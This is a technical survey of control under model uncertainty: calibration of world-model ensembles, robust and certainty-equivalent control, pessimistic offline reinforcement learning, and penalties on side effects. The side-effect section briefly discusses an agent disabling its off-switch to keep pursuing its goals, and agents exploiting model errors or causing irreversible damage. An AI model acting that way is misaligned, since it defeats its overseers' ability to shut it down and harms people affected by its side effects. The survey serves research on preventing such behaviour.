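A controller that chooses new actions also changes which errors its model makes. To allow for this in predictive control, *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the possible states into regions and widens the interval in each. For example, if the probability of any set of errors in a region can shift by at most 5 percentage points, an interval built for 95% coverage still covers at least 90%. The method requires knowing how large the shift can be. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the difficulty of measuring such shifts, especially with many variables, as the main obstacle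 to using these methods in practice.

The problem gets worse when people react to the controller. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car planning a path past a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car's model predicted that the pedestrian would walk straight on. The planner kept the car outside a margin around that predicted path, which was supposed to contain the pedestrian's real path 90% of the time.

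When the margin was set once and left fixed, its coverage fell to near zero. Recalibrating after every round of 1,000 trials also failed in the early rounds. The first margin was very wide and kept the car away from the pedestrian. The pedestrian's path was therefore fairly predictable, and recalibration produced a small margin. The car then drove closer, and the pedestrian reacted more strongly than in any of the recorded trials.

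Their repair adds an allowance for the reaction to the next plan. If the newly measured margin q is smaller than the current margin r, the next margin is:

next margin = (q + κ × r) / (1 + κ)

Here κ limits how much the measured margin can grow for each metre that the planned margin changes. In a second simulation, of drones, the planned margin r started at 8 metres, the measured margin q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next planned margin was 3.8 metres instead of 1.31. In the car simulation, the repaired margin kept its coverage at the 90% target and settled about 45% wider than the fixed one.

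In the drone simulation, every method avoided collisions, even the unrepaired ones, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. So the repair's value depends on how strongly others react. The repair also requires a safe first plan and a trustworthy estimate of κ that is below 1. Engineers might estimate κ for pedestrians from many trials, but nobody has a comparable figure for farmers choosing crops or rival operators on a grid.

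### Do the estimates predict real errors in learned models?

Recent tests suggest that ensembles of learned world models often rank errors well in familiar conditions but understate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines RWM-U, a learned simulator for training four-legged robots. RWM-U has an ensemble of five predictors, and training lowers a robot policy's score where the predictors disagree. Singh used 200 seconds of recorded movement, apparently from a conventional simulator, which gave 20 separate stretches of 400 steps.

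Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated bell curve. The spread was too small by a factor of 6.6 one step ahead, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368, so no single multiplier could correct it at every horizon.

The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, which limits how far they can disagree. RWM-U also averages their predictions at each step and feeds the average back to all five, so they never follow separate trajectories and their disagreement doesn't build up as the errors do. Singh measured the effect of letting each predictor continue from its own output.

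| Ensemble | Tested on | Errors within one standard deviation over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RWM-U as released | Recordings it may have trained on | 4.6% |
| RWM-U, with each predictor continuing from its own output | The same recordings | 33% |
| Singh's ensembles of five with shared parts, each continuing from its own output | Recordings held out of training | 42% |
| Singh's ensembles of three trained separately, each continuing from its own output | Recordings held out of training | 48% |
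| A calibrated bell curve | | 68% |

Singh also tried rescaling the spread separately for each horizon, using some recordings to set the multipliers and others to test them. On recordings that the models had not trained on, this brought overall coverage to 67% over 100 steps, but only 72 of the 180 individual checks were calibrated. Very large errors were still more common than they would be under a bell curve. The study covers one robot with one way of walking. Singh trained no policy, so it doesn't show how much the false confidence would harm a controller's performance.

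Each predictor in RWM-U also estimates the randomness in the system, but this estimate was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error. Singh traced this to the training method, which draws a random sample from the prediction and penalises its squared error. On average that penalty equals (mean − truth)² + σ², where σ is the predicted randomness, so training pushes σ towards zero however random the world is. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also found that the randomness predicted by a common type of world model was badly calibrated, and used a separate ensemble instead.

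Ensembles can also fail to detect that a model's predictions have become unrealistic. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of model used in the Dreamer agents, which learn from images. They trained it on four simulated tasks, five times each, and added an ensemble of five predictors. They then had the model predict 50 steps ahead from unfamiliar states and compared its predictions with what happened when a simulator carried out the same actions.

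The disagreement started high, as it should, but soon dropped to the level seen for familiar states while the error in the body's position kept growing. The imagined sequences seem to have drifted back to situations common in training, where the predictors agree. Similarly, the weather model trained without strong storms predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken. The imagined sequences also overestimated the rewards, so a policy trained on them could learn to be overconfident. Berger and colleagues' evidence for the drift is mainly visual, and they say the drift still needs a formal explanation.

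In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested how well disagreement among five copies of a model of a simulated running cheetah tracked the error in their predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions resembled those of a trained policy, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. In tests of imitation learning, *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) likewise found that disagreement generally rose with error near the expert's demonstrations, but that the relation was weaker and irregular further away.

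A natural fix is to combine disagreement with a measure of how far the situation is from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking for the model on which Vakalis developed it, but when applied unchanged to two other types of model, it lowered the rank correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388. Designers would therefore have to test such a fix again on each new type of model.

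Because disagreement is a poorer guide to error in unfamiliar conditions, a low score is weak evidence that an optimiser's unusual plan is safe.

### Checking predictions while the controller runs

Operators can also compare each prediction with the next measurement and raise an alarm when the two diverge. Suppose the error in the dam's daily water balance normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 million cubic metres, independently from day to day, and then a leak of 1 million cubic metres a day begins. An alarm that sounds when the lake is 3 million cubic metres short of that day's prediction would take about 44 days on average to detect the leak.

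A running total finds the leak faster, in about 10 days on average. Each day the monitor adds the shortfall minus 0.5 to the total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and sounds the alarm when it passes 5. This also gives fewer false alarms, about one every two and a half years instead of one every two years.

This calculation assumes the designers know how the errors normally vary. Barber and colleagues mention tests based on conformal ranks, which avoid that assumption. Such a test can start with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 whenever a new error is in the larger half of all errors so far, and by 0.5 otherwise. If conditions haven't changed, the bet is fair, and the chance the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs. If a change puts every new error in the larger half, the stake passes 100 after 12 steps.

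The monitor's choice of error measure also matters. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) gave a learned model wrong figures for the mass and thrust of the machine it was controlling, too high in one case and too low in the other. The case with the lower median prediction error had the lower success rate, so a monitor that tracked only the typical error would have favoured the worse case. Ranking the cases by their largest errors gave the correct order.

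Some monitors try to warn of failures before they happen. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a monitor that predicts whether a running system will meet a stated requirement, using an interval widened to allow for changed conditions. The monitor met its 80% target in the test, but so did the version without the widening, so the test gives little evidence of how much the widening helps.

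A live check can find only errors that affect what the sensors measure. It would have missed the dam model's wrong river limit until the flood, and the fishery model's error for as long as the stock stayed at 30.

The time available to check a model differs greatly between systems. A check that needs ten measurements would take ten years in a fishery surveyed once a year. In Spain, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first transformer trip, so only an automatic system could have acted on an alarm triggered by that trip.

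## Choosing actions when the model is uncertain

A controller can use an uncertainty estimate to choose its actions as well as to trigger an alarm. Researchers disagree about how the estimate should affect that choice, and a single decision can illustrate why.

Suppose the designers of the dam controller have two models of the river below. Under model 1 the river can carry 20 units a day without flooding, and under model 2 it can carry only 10. Nobody has seen a flow above 10. Before a storm, the controller can keep the lake full and rely on model 1 (action A), or it can lower the lake early (action B). The scores are invented.

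| Action | Score if model 1 is true | Score if model 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep the lake full | 100 | −200 |
| B: lower the lake early | 60 | 40 |

Under certainty equivalence the controller acts on the likelier model, so it picks A whenever model 1 is more likely than not. A worst-case rule compares −200 with 40 and picks B, whatever the probabilities. Expected value weights each score by its probability. If model 1 has probability p:

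value of A = 100p − 200(1 − p) = 300p − 200

value of B = 60p + 40(1 − p) = 20p + 40

B is better until p reaches 240/280, or about 0.86, and A is better above that.

| Probability of model 1 | Likelier model | Worst case | Expected value (A against B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | B (−20 against 52) |
| 80% | A | B | B (40 against 56) |
| 90% | A | B | A (70 against 58) |
| 99% | A | B | A (97 against 59.8) |

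When p is 0.8, acting on the likelier model gives up 16 points on average, because that rule ignores how bad a flood would be. When p is 0.99, the worst-case rule gives up 37 points on average to guard against a one-in-a-hundred chance. Maximising expected value avoids both mistakes, but only if p is about right. If the engineers' estimates of p run from 0.8 to 0.9, the rule picks B for the lower estimates and A for the higher ones, and records of small flows can't show which estimate is right. Designers can also combine rules. If they maximise expected value but allow at most a 1% chance of a flood, the controller picks B until p reaches 0.99.

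### Planning for every model in a set

Robust control means choosing actions that work acceptably for every model in a stated set. The set may be a short list, a range for each parameter, or every unmodelled effect up to a certain size. In the strictest version, the controller scores each plan by its worst result under any model in the set and chooses the plan with the highest score.

Robust model predictive control also requires the plan to respect every limit under every model. Checking all the possibilities soon becomes impractical. With three possible inflows a day, a ten-day plan has 59,049 possible futures. Engineers therefore often plan a single path and keep a margin around it wide enough to contain all the others, a method called tube model predictive control.

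In the first section's example, the lake holds 80 and can hold 100, the river can carry 10 a day, and the forecast inflows are 4, 4, 30 and 14. Suppose each day's forecast may be wrong by up to 1. The controller plans a path for the lake and then, each day, adds half of any excess over that path to the planned release. The excess follows this rule:

excess tomorrow ≤ ½ × excess today + 1

It can therefore never exceed 2, so the plan must keep the lake at 98 or lower. Planned releases must stay at 9 or lower, because the correction may add 1 and the river carries only 10. Under these limits the controller has to release 34 over the four days, or 8.5 a day, instead of the 8 a day it would choose if it treated the forecast as exact. The town ends up with 2 units less in the lake, but no sequence of errors of that size can cause a flood.

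If each forecast may be wrong by up to 3, the margin becomes 6 and planned releases must stay at 7 or lower. The controller would then have to release 38 in four days but could plan for only 28, so the method finds no plan. No other method could guarantee safety either, because 64 might arrive and the lake and river together have room for only 60. With errors of up to 1.5, the method again finds no plan, although releasing 10 every day would be safe. The margin makes the calculation easy but rules out some plans that would have worked.

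### Sets that are too wide and still miss the truth

Suppose a model has ten uncertain parameters with independent errors, and the designers give each a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The chance that all ten ranges contain their true values is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The worst case in this set of ranges puts all ten parameters at their bad ends together, and the chance that all ten are that bad or worse is about one in ten trillion. A controller designed for this worst case protects against something that will almost certainly never happen, and its performance still isn't guaranteed, because the true values may lie outside the set.

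A better-shaped set can leave out the corner where every parameter takes its worst value. If the errors follow bell curves, the designers can include every combination within 4 standard deviations of the best estimate, measuring distance across all ten parameters at once. This set contains the true values 90% of the time and excludes the corner, which is 5.2 standard deviations away.

Changing the parameter ranges cannot make up for a missing part of the model. A cautious designer might assume that the hillside that sheds 40% of the first 50 millimetres of rain and 90% of the rest sheds a fixed share of between 35% and 45%. That range predicts 52 to 67 millimetres of runoff from a 150-millimetre storm, but the true figure is 110. To include 110, the range would have to reach 73%. The controller would then prepare for 37 millimetres of runoff from an ordinary 50-millimetre storm that produces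 20, and would keep emptying the lake unnecessarily.

Engineers can allow for effects missing from the model without knowing what they are, by requiring the controller to stay stable under any extra effect up to a certain size, though they still have to choose that size. The adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues made unstable had no such allowance.

### The case for and against certainty equivalence

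Part of the case for robust control comes from a discovery about the stability margins of optimal controllers, meaning how much model error they can tolerate. By 1977 engineers knew that the standard optimal controller for linear systems with quadratic penalties kept the loop stable if the system responded to its actions at any strength above half of what the model predicted. This result assumed that the controller could measure the whole state, but most real controllers estimate the state from a few noisy measurements and act on the estimate as if it were true.

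Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins such a controller is sure to have. His whole abstract is "There are none." He proved it with a system that has two states and one measurement. The loop becomes unstable if the real system responds more strongly than the model by a factor of:

1 + 1/(d × f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on deviations, and σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances. A response 6% too strong is enough to destabilise the loop when both are 1, and 0.7% is enough when both are 100. *doyle counterexample*, an informal note from a Norwegian university, works through the first case and finds that a response 8% too weak also destabilises the loop. A simple conventional controller kept the same system stable however strong the response became.

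Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design, though his example doesn't show that every optimal controller is fragile. He also suggested building the estimator as if the system had extra noise, which makes the controller rely less on its model. In the Norwegian note, this eventually restored the full margins in one variant of the example but made the original version worse.

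Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, make the opposite case for the same kind of problem. They compared certainty equivalence with a robust controller that Dean and colleagues had designed. If ε is the largest error in the model's parameters, the extra cost compared with the best possible controller is at most:

certainty equivalence: C₁ × ε²

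robust controller: C₂ × ε

C₁ and C₂ depend on the system. When the error shrinks by a factor of 10, the limit for certainty equivalence shrinks by a factor of 100, but the limit for the robust controller shrinks only by a factor of 10.

The square appears because the penalty changes very little near the best setting. Suppose the dam's controller releases an extra K times the lake's excess each day, inflows vary at random, and the penalty is the square of the excess plus the square of the extra release. The best K is 0.618. If the model understates the flow through the gates by 10%, the controller picks 0.647 and its average penalty is 0.15% above the minimum. The penalty is 0.6% above the minimum if the model understates the flow by 20%, and only 2.7% above if it does so by 40%.

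The proof holds only when ε is small enough, and Mania and colleagues stress that it must be much smaller to guarantee stability under certainty equivalence than under the robust controller. They conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate, and earlier experiments by Dean and colleagues support this. The result from Mania and colleagues doesn't contradict Doyle, who asked what margin holds for every system, because their limit on the error depends on the particular system and is tiny for a fragile one.

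Their ε also measures only errors in the model's numbers. Suppose the dam's readings arrive two days late and the model omits the delay. By the formula for late corrections, the lake is stable only if K is below 2 × sin(18°), which is 0.618, exactly the value that looked best. At that value the swings in the lake's level would never die away, and with the 10% error that seemed harmless, they would grow.

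Hard limits are another reason for caution, but not in every case. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that with quadratic penalties and a one-step horizon, certainty equivalence stays optimal even when the actions have limits. This is because the average of (x + chance error)² is the square of the average plus the variance of the error, and no action changes that variance. For longer horizons, the result holds only in some states. A dam controller that treats its forecast as exact is therefore more likely to choose well when the lake is half empty than when it is nearly full.

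### Pessimism in learned controllers

In offline reinforcement learning, a controller learns from past records without trying anything on the real system. This would suit a power grid or dam, but the records contain nothing about actions nobody took. A learned model's predictions about those actions are guesses, which can lead to model exploitation. Pessimistic methods counter this by giving lower scores to actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain.

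Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × u

Here u is the model's uncertainty about what the action will do, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. In the opening example, with a 90% probability on model 1, A has an average score of 70 and a standard deviation of 90, while B has an average of 58 and a standard deviation of 6. If u is the standard deviation, A leads by 61 to 57.4 when λ is 0.1, and B leads by 56.8 to 52 when λ is 0.2.

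Yu and colleagues proved that the adjusted score never exceeds the policy's real score if u is at least as large as the model's true error and λ is large enough. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and each counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, no state can be worth more than 10, which limits how much an error in predicting the next state can distort the score. Subtracting the largest possible distortion at every step requires a λ of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The proof also implies that the learned policy should do about as well as the operators who produced the records, because the model is most accurate about what they did.

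No known method supplies such a u for a neural network. Yu and colleagues instead trained several models and used the largest standard deviation any of them predicted. They admit that this has no theoretical guarantee, and they left λ for the user to choose. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later versions usually measure how much the models disagree.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, instead classify each combination of state and action as known or unknown. They count it as known only if they can guarantee that the model's error there is at most α. Any unknown combination leads to a made-up state called HALT, which the controller can't leave and where it receives a penalty at every later step. Some combinations count as unknown even though the model is accurate there, because the researchers can't guarantee that accuracy.

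The rule sacrifices little reward if the best policy stays in known conditions for a long time. With rewards of up to 1 and the same discounting, a policy that first meets unknown conditions at step 50 loses at most about 0.1 out of a possible 10. If it meets them at step 5, the theory gives no useful limit. The protection also weakens as the horizon grows. With α at 0.01, the pessimistic model can overestimate a policy's score by up to 1.8 out of 10 when the effective horizon is 10 steps. At 100 steps, the limit is 198, which exceeds the maximum score of 100.

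MOPO lets a controller take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the episode at the first such step. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MOReL's construction but replaces the penalty with a reward of zero from then on. A reward of zero discourages risky steps only if ordinary rewards are positive. A dam controller that can only lose points could score better by ending the episode early than by continuing.

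### How well pessimism works

In the original tests, simulated figures learned to run from recorded movement. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. MOPO had the highest average on 6 of 12 sets of recordings. On one set, which mixed expert and weaker behaviour by a hopping figure, it scored 23.7, while plain imitation scored 111.9. MOPO did better when the task changed. Trained on recordings of a simulated cheetah running and then used to make it jump, MOPO earned 4,017 points, more than double the best recording. The same method without the penalty earned 2,971. MOReL was best or tied for best in 12 of 20 tests.

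Later methods have outperformed both. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists average scores on a revised version of the 12 running tests: 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. The paper's own method has no penalty and scored 80.1. It trains 100 models, picks one at random for each imagined sequence, and maximises the average result. It still ends a sequence early if the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records.

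Whether pessimism helped depended on the records. Ni and colleagues sorted 33 sets by quality and by how many different situations they covered. Their method was among the best on 5 of the 11 poor sets, 5 of the 7 decent sets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 decent sets with narrow coverage. A small penalty hardly changed its average score on the running tests, and a large one cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one narrow set, though, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The records of a well-run grid resemble the narrow sets, because operators have made similar, competent choices for decades.

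*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) covers seven test sets modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and health care, with long delays and outside disturbances. Among the existing methods it compared, the strongest was TD3+BC, which keeps the controller close to the recorded actions and did better than two pessimistic methods that use a learned model. The tests are simulations, but their delays and disturbances make them more like a power grid than the simulated running cheetah is.

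Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a four-legged robot to walk using only recorded data and a MOPO-style penalty, then ran the result on the real machine. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly under the real dynamics, and some couldn't walk at all. With λ at 2 or more, the policies stayed so close to familiar behaviour that they learned little. Their model is an early version of RWM-U, the simulator that Singh tested, so a λ that suits short imagined sequences may be too small for long ones.

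Choosing λ is the main obstacle for large systems. Ni and colleagues tuned their method's settings by running each candidate in the true environment and keeping the best, which they note is common practice, including for the methods they compared. Operators of a live grid generally cannot test several controllers this way safely, and if they could, they would have much less need for offline learning. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a learned controller running the energy system of a real research factory, and leaves offline learning to future work.

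### Acting in order to learn

A pessimistic controller avoids actions whose effects are uncertain, so it never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller's actions both steer the system and produce the data from which the controller learns how the system works. He called control that takes account of both effects dual control.

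The best action in the opening example can change if the storm is the first of ten. Suppose normal variation hides the difference between 60 and 40, so the operators learn almost nothing about the river from B, but learn at once from A which model is right. If they try A once and then use the better action, the total is 1,000 under model 1 and −200 + 9 × 40 = 160 under model 2. If they always choose B, the totals are 600 and 400. Trying A is better on average when p is above 0.375, compared with 0.86 for a single storm. At p = 0.6, A is worth trying even though its expected score in the first storm is −20.

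Under that calculation, the information gained from a flood can justify it, but a town may reasonably disagree. A controlled test can do much less harm. The operators could release 12 for an hour in dry weather while people watched the banks. At 60%, knowing the right model in advance raises the expected score of each storm from 52 to 76, so a test that identified the right model would be worth up to 24 points a storm. Waiting for such information has a value of its own when an action can't be undone.

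Exact dual control is rarely practical because, at every step of the horizon, the controller has to plan for how each possible action would change what it will know later. Simpler methods capture some of the benefit. Ni and colleagues trained agents to choose between two options over 100 rounds. In the training records, one option gave a reward half the time, and there was no data on the other. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always took the known option. An agent without a penalty tried the unknown option briefly and then settled on the better of the two. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the unknown option was bad, and much better when it was good.

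Mania and colleagues studied a controller that acts on its best estimate, adds small random changes to its actions, and shrinks those changes as it learns. Its total loss over T steps grows roughly with √T, while the upper limit on the loss of a robust controller that explores in a similar way grows with T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, these come to 1,000 and 10,000 after a million steps. The result again requires a linear system and a small enough starting error.

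Fisheries scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn argued that managers should treat catch limits as experiments, an approach that became known as adaptive management. In its passive form, managers update their models with each year's data and act on the best one. In Boettiger's simulations, that kind of updating led the manager into the forecast trap. In the active form, managers choose some catches for what they will learn from them.

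With the two invented fishery models from earlier, such an experiment might mean giving up three years of catch. Both models predict a yearly growth of 8.4 fish at a stock of 30, but the true model puts the most productive stock at 50 and its rival puts it at 30. If the manager stops fishing for three years, the stock grows to 58 under the true model and to 52 under the rival, a difference that a good survey could detect.

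| | If the most productive stock is 30 | If it is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch given up over three years | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Extra fish caught on returning to the best stock | 22.1 | 7.8 |
| Net cost of the experiment | 3.1 | 17.4 |
| Gain in every later year | 0 | 1.6 |

The experiment loses about four months' catch if the manager was right, but if the manager was wrong, later catches make up for the loss in 11 years. Crews and processing plants may not survive three years without income, though, and the people who lose out may not be those who benefit later.

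Fishery managers ran an experiment of this kind off north-western Australia in the 1980s. Valuable fish had declined after years of trawling, and one possible reason was that the nets were tearing up the sponges and corals where the fish lived. The managers closed some areas to trawlers and left others open. The valuable fish recovered in the closed areas, which supported the habitat explanation over the other explanations.

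Such experiments are uncommon. In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts in which he had taken part, and only seven had led to large experiments. Managers worried about the cost and about harm to sensitive species. These objections are real, but some amount to preferring a familiar loss to an unfamiliar one.

BPA's routine test signals on the western grid are a modest version of dual control. Operators can learn from them how the grid behaves under that day's conditions, but not which relays will trip at voltages the grid has never reached, and no operator would raise the voltage that far just to test this.

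## Reversible actions and penalties on impact

An operator who doesn't know which model is right can still ask whether a mistake could be corrected. An action is reversible if people can restore the earlier state within an acceptable time and cost. A dam's operator can correct a small change to the gates within hours, but can't reverse the extinction of a fish species.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a utility is considering a project it could never undo. The project would gain 100 with probability 0.6 and lose 120 otherwise, so building now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average. If the utility can instead spend 10 on a year's delay and a study that reveals the outcome in advance, it will build only if the project would gain. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 on average.

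Claude Henry described this gain in 1974, as did Arrow and Fisher in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Arrow and Fisher asked when to develop a piece of wild land if nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. They began with another economist's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of chance as certain, a mistake that certainty equivalence can also lead to.

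Economists call the value of learning before an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present.

| Assumption | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 50 | Wait |
| The study is right only 80% of the time | 12 | 28.4 | Wait |
| The study reveals nothing | 12 | 2 | Build |
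| The utility can undo a bad project for a total loss of 20 | 52 | 50 | Build |
| Waiting costs 50 | 12 | 10 | Build |

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value used by the economists Dixit and Pindyck. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds if the land stays undeveloped, which here is 50 − 2 = 48. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net advantage of holding back, which is 50 − 12 = 38. The second figure already accounts for the 10 lost by waiting, so an analyst who subtracted the 10 again would count it twice.

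Irreversibility doesn't always favour leaving nature alone. The OECD points out that money spent on equipment that serves only one purpose, such as a fishing fleet, is hard to recover. A utility can't recover the cost of an expensive fish ladder either, so it may have reason to study the fish before building one.

### Penalising lost options

The utility in the example knew what it might gain or lose. A controller usually doesn't have this information about side effects, because its objective leaves them out. Researchers have therefore tried giving learned agents a general penalty for changing or reducing what remains possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it as:

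adjusted reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

The penalty measures the agent's effects against a baseline state, and β sets the penalty's weight. A strict ban on irreversible actions would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent can still break them if the reward outweighs the penalty.

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Once the task requires one irreversible action, the agent has no reason to avoid others. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent has put out of reach:

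relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s, and 0 if it can't. A discounted version also accounts for how long this takes. Suppose the lake and river could be in any of ten states. A sudden release that destroys the spawning beds rules out four of them, so the penalty is 0.4. A release that only washes away a footpath rules out one, so the penalty is 0.1. The simpler measure would give 1 in both cases.

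Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over the goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / (sum over the goals of Q(doing nothing))

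Q is the best total score the agent could still earn on that goal after the action. Suppose the extra goals for the dam are a full lake, a river deep enough for boats and healthy spawning beds, and each has a Q of 10 if the controller does nothing. A sudden release changes these values to 8, 9 and 1, so its scaled penalty is 12/30 = 0.4. A gradual release changes them to 9, 10 and 9, for a penalty of 0.07. If the sudden release earns a task reward of 1 and the gradual one 0.8, the gradual release scores higher when λ is 1, at 0.73 compared with 0.6. When λ is 0.5, the sudden release scores higher, at 0.8 compared with 0.77.

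The extra goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in the original tests, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Breaking expensive equipment, for example, makes it harder to manufacture almost anything.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue every goal better than one that people are about to shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch. But counting gains also discourages useful improvements, such as restoring a marsh.

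*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done later in the same place. Its agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete unknown future tasks. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applied a similar idea to a simulated robot that moves blocks, by including the expected effort of later tasks when choosing a plan. The robot put a block aside in a free area, whereas an ordinary planner left it in a place that the next task needed.

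### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline determines which changes count as the agent's doing. Each of the usual options has a fault.

| Baseline | What it compares with | Fault | Example at a dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent resists changes made by nature or other people | The controller blocks the spring flood that would reshape a sandbank |
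| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It saves a drying marsh, earns its reward, then lets the marsh dry out |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to clean up after itself | It opens a side gate to let a boat through, and leaving the gate open becomes the default |

Krakovna and colleagues used a sushi dish on a conveyor belt to demonstrate the fault in penalizing departures from the starting state. A customer will eat the dish when it reaches the end of the belt. Because the eaten dish can never return, an agent penalized in this way takes the dish off the belt.

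In 2020 they defined this interference exactly. A penalty causes it if an agent with no task could score better by departing from the baseline. Suppose a sandbank will wash away unless the controller intervenes, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible, without comparison to a baseline, will save the sandbank unless tasks that need it gone are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need it there. Their remedy is to ignore any future task that would have become impossible under the baseline. They proved that this prevents interference in deterministic environments.

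Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to avoid the inaction fault, in which an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back to break. Comparing single steps misses delayed effects, so they also use a model to predict what would happen over the next several steps if the agent did nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline in a revised version of their 2018 paper, but in 2020 they recommended returning to a baseline of inaction from the start. In their example, an agent opens a door on its way to the shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for opening the door, but once the door is open the broken vase is already the default, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

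The agent should close the door but shouldn't return the vase to the belt. The 2020 paper suggests handling this difference through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe and not only at the moment of rescue. For a dam, designers would have to reward a healthy marsh every month instead of rewarding its rescue once.

Chance complicates the comparison further. If a visitor breaks a vase one time in ten, the agent shouldn't prevent that breakage or break the vase the other nine times. Its actions therefore have to be compared with inaction under the same random events, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do that outside a simulation. The problem is partly solvable for the dam because the rain doesn't depend on the gates. After a storm, engineers can rerun the water balance with the inflow that actually arrived and a different release, but they can't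 rerun the farmers' decisions.

### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

The first tests used gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds where an agent moves between squares. In 2019, Turner and colleagues' full method passed all five of their tests, while an agent with no penalty failed three and relative reachability failed two. But all the agents compared planned with perfect models, except the unpenalised one and a version of Turner and colleagues' method that learned without a model. That version failed the off-switch test because it couldn't predict the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

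The 2020 tests by Krakovna and colleagues included puzzles in which the agent has to move boxes to collect coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Side effects with two coins | Side effects with three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
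| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start stopped helping when the task itself was irreversible. The exact future-task method ran out of memory with three coins, and the neural network that replaced it made mistakes. Relative reachability is also hard to compute when there are many states, because its exact form compares every pair of them, which means a billion billion pairs in a world with a billion states.

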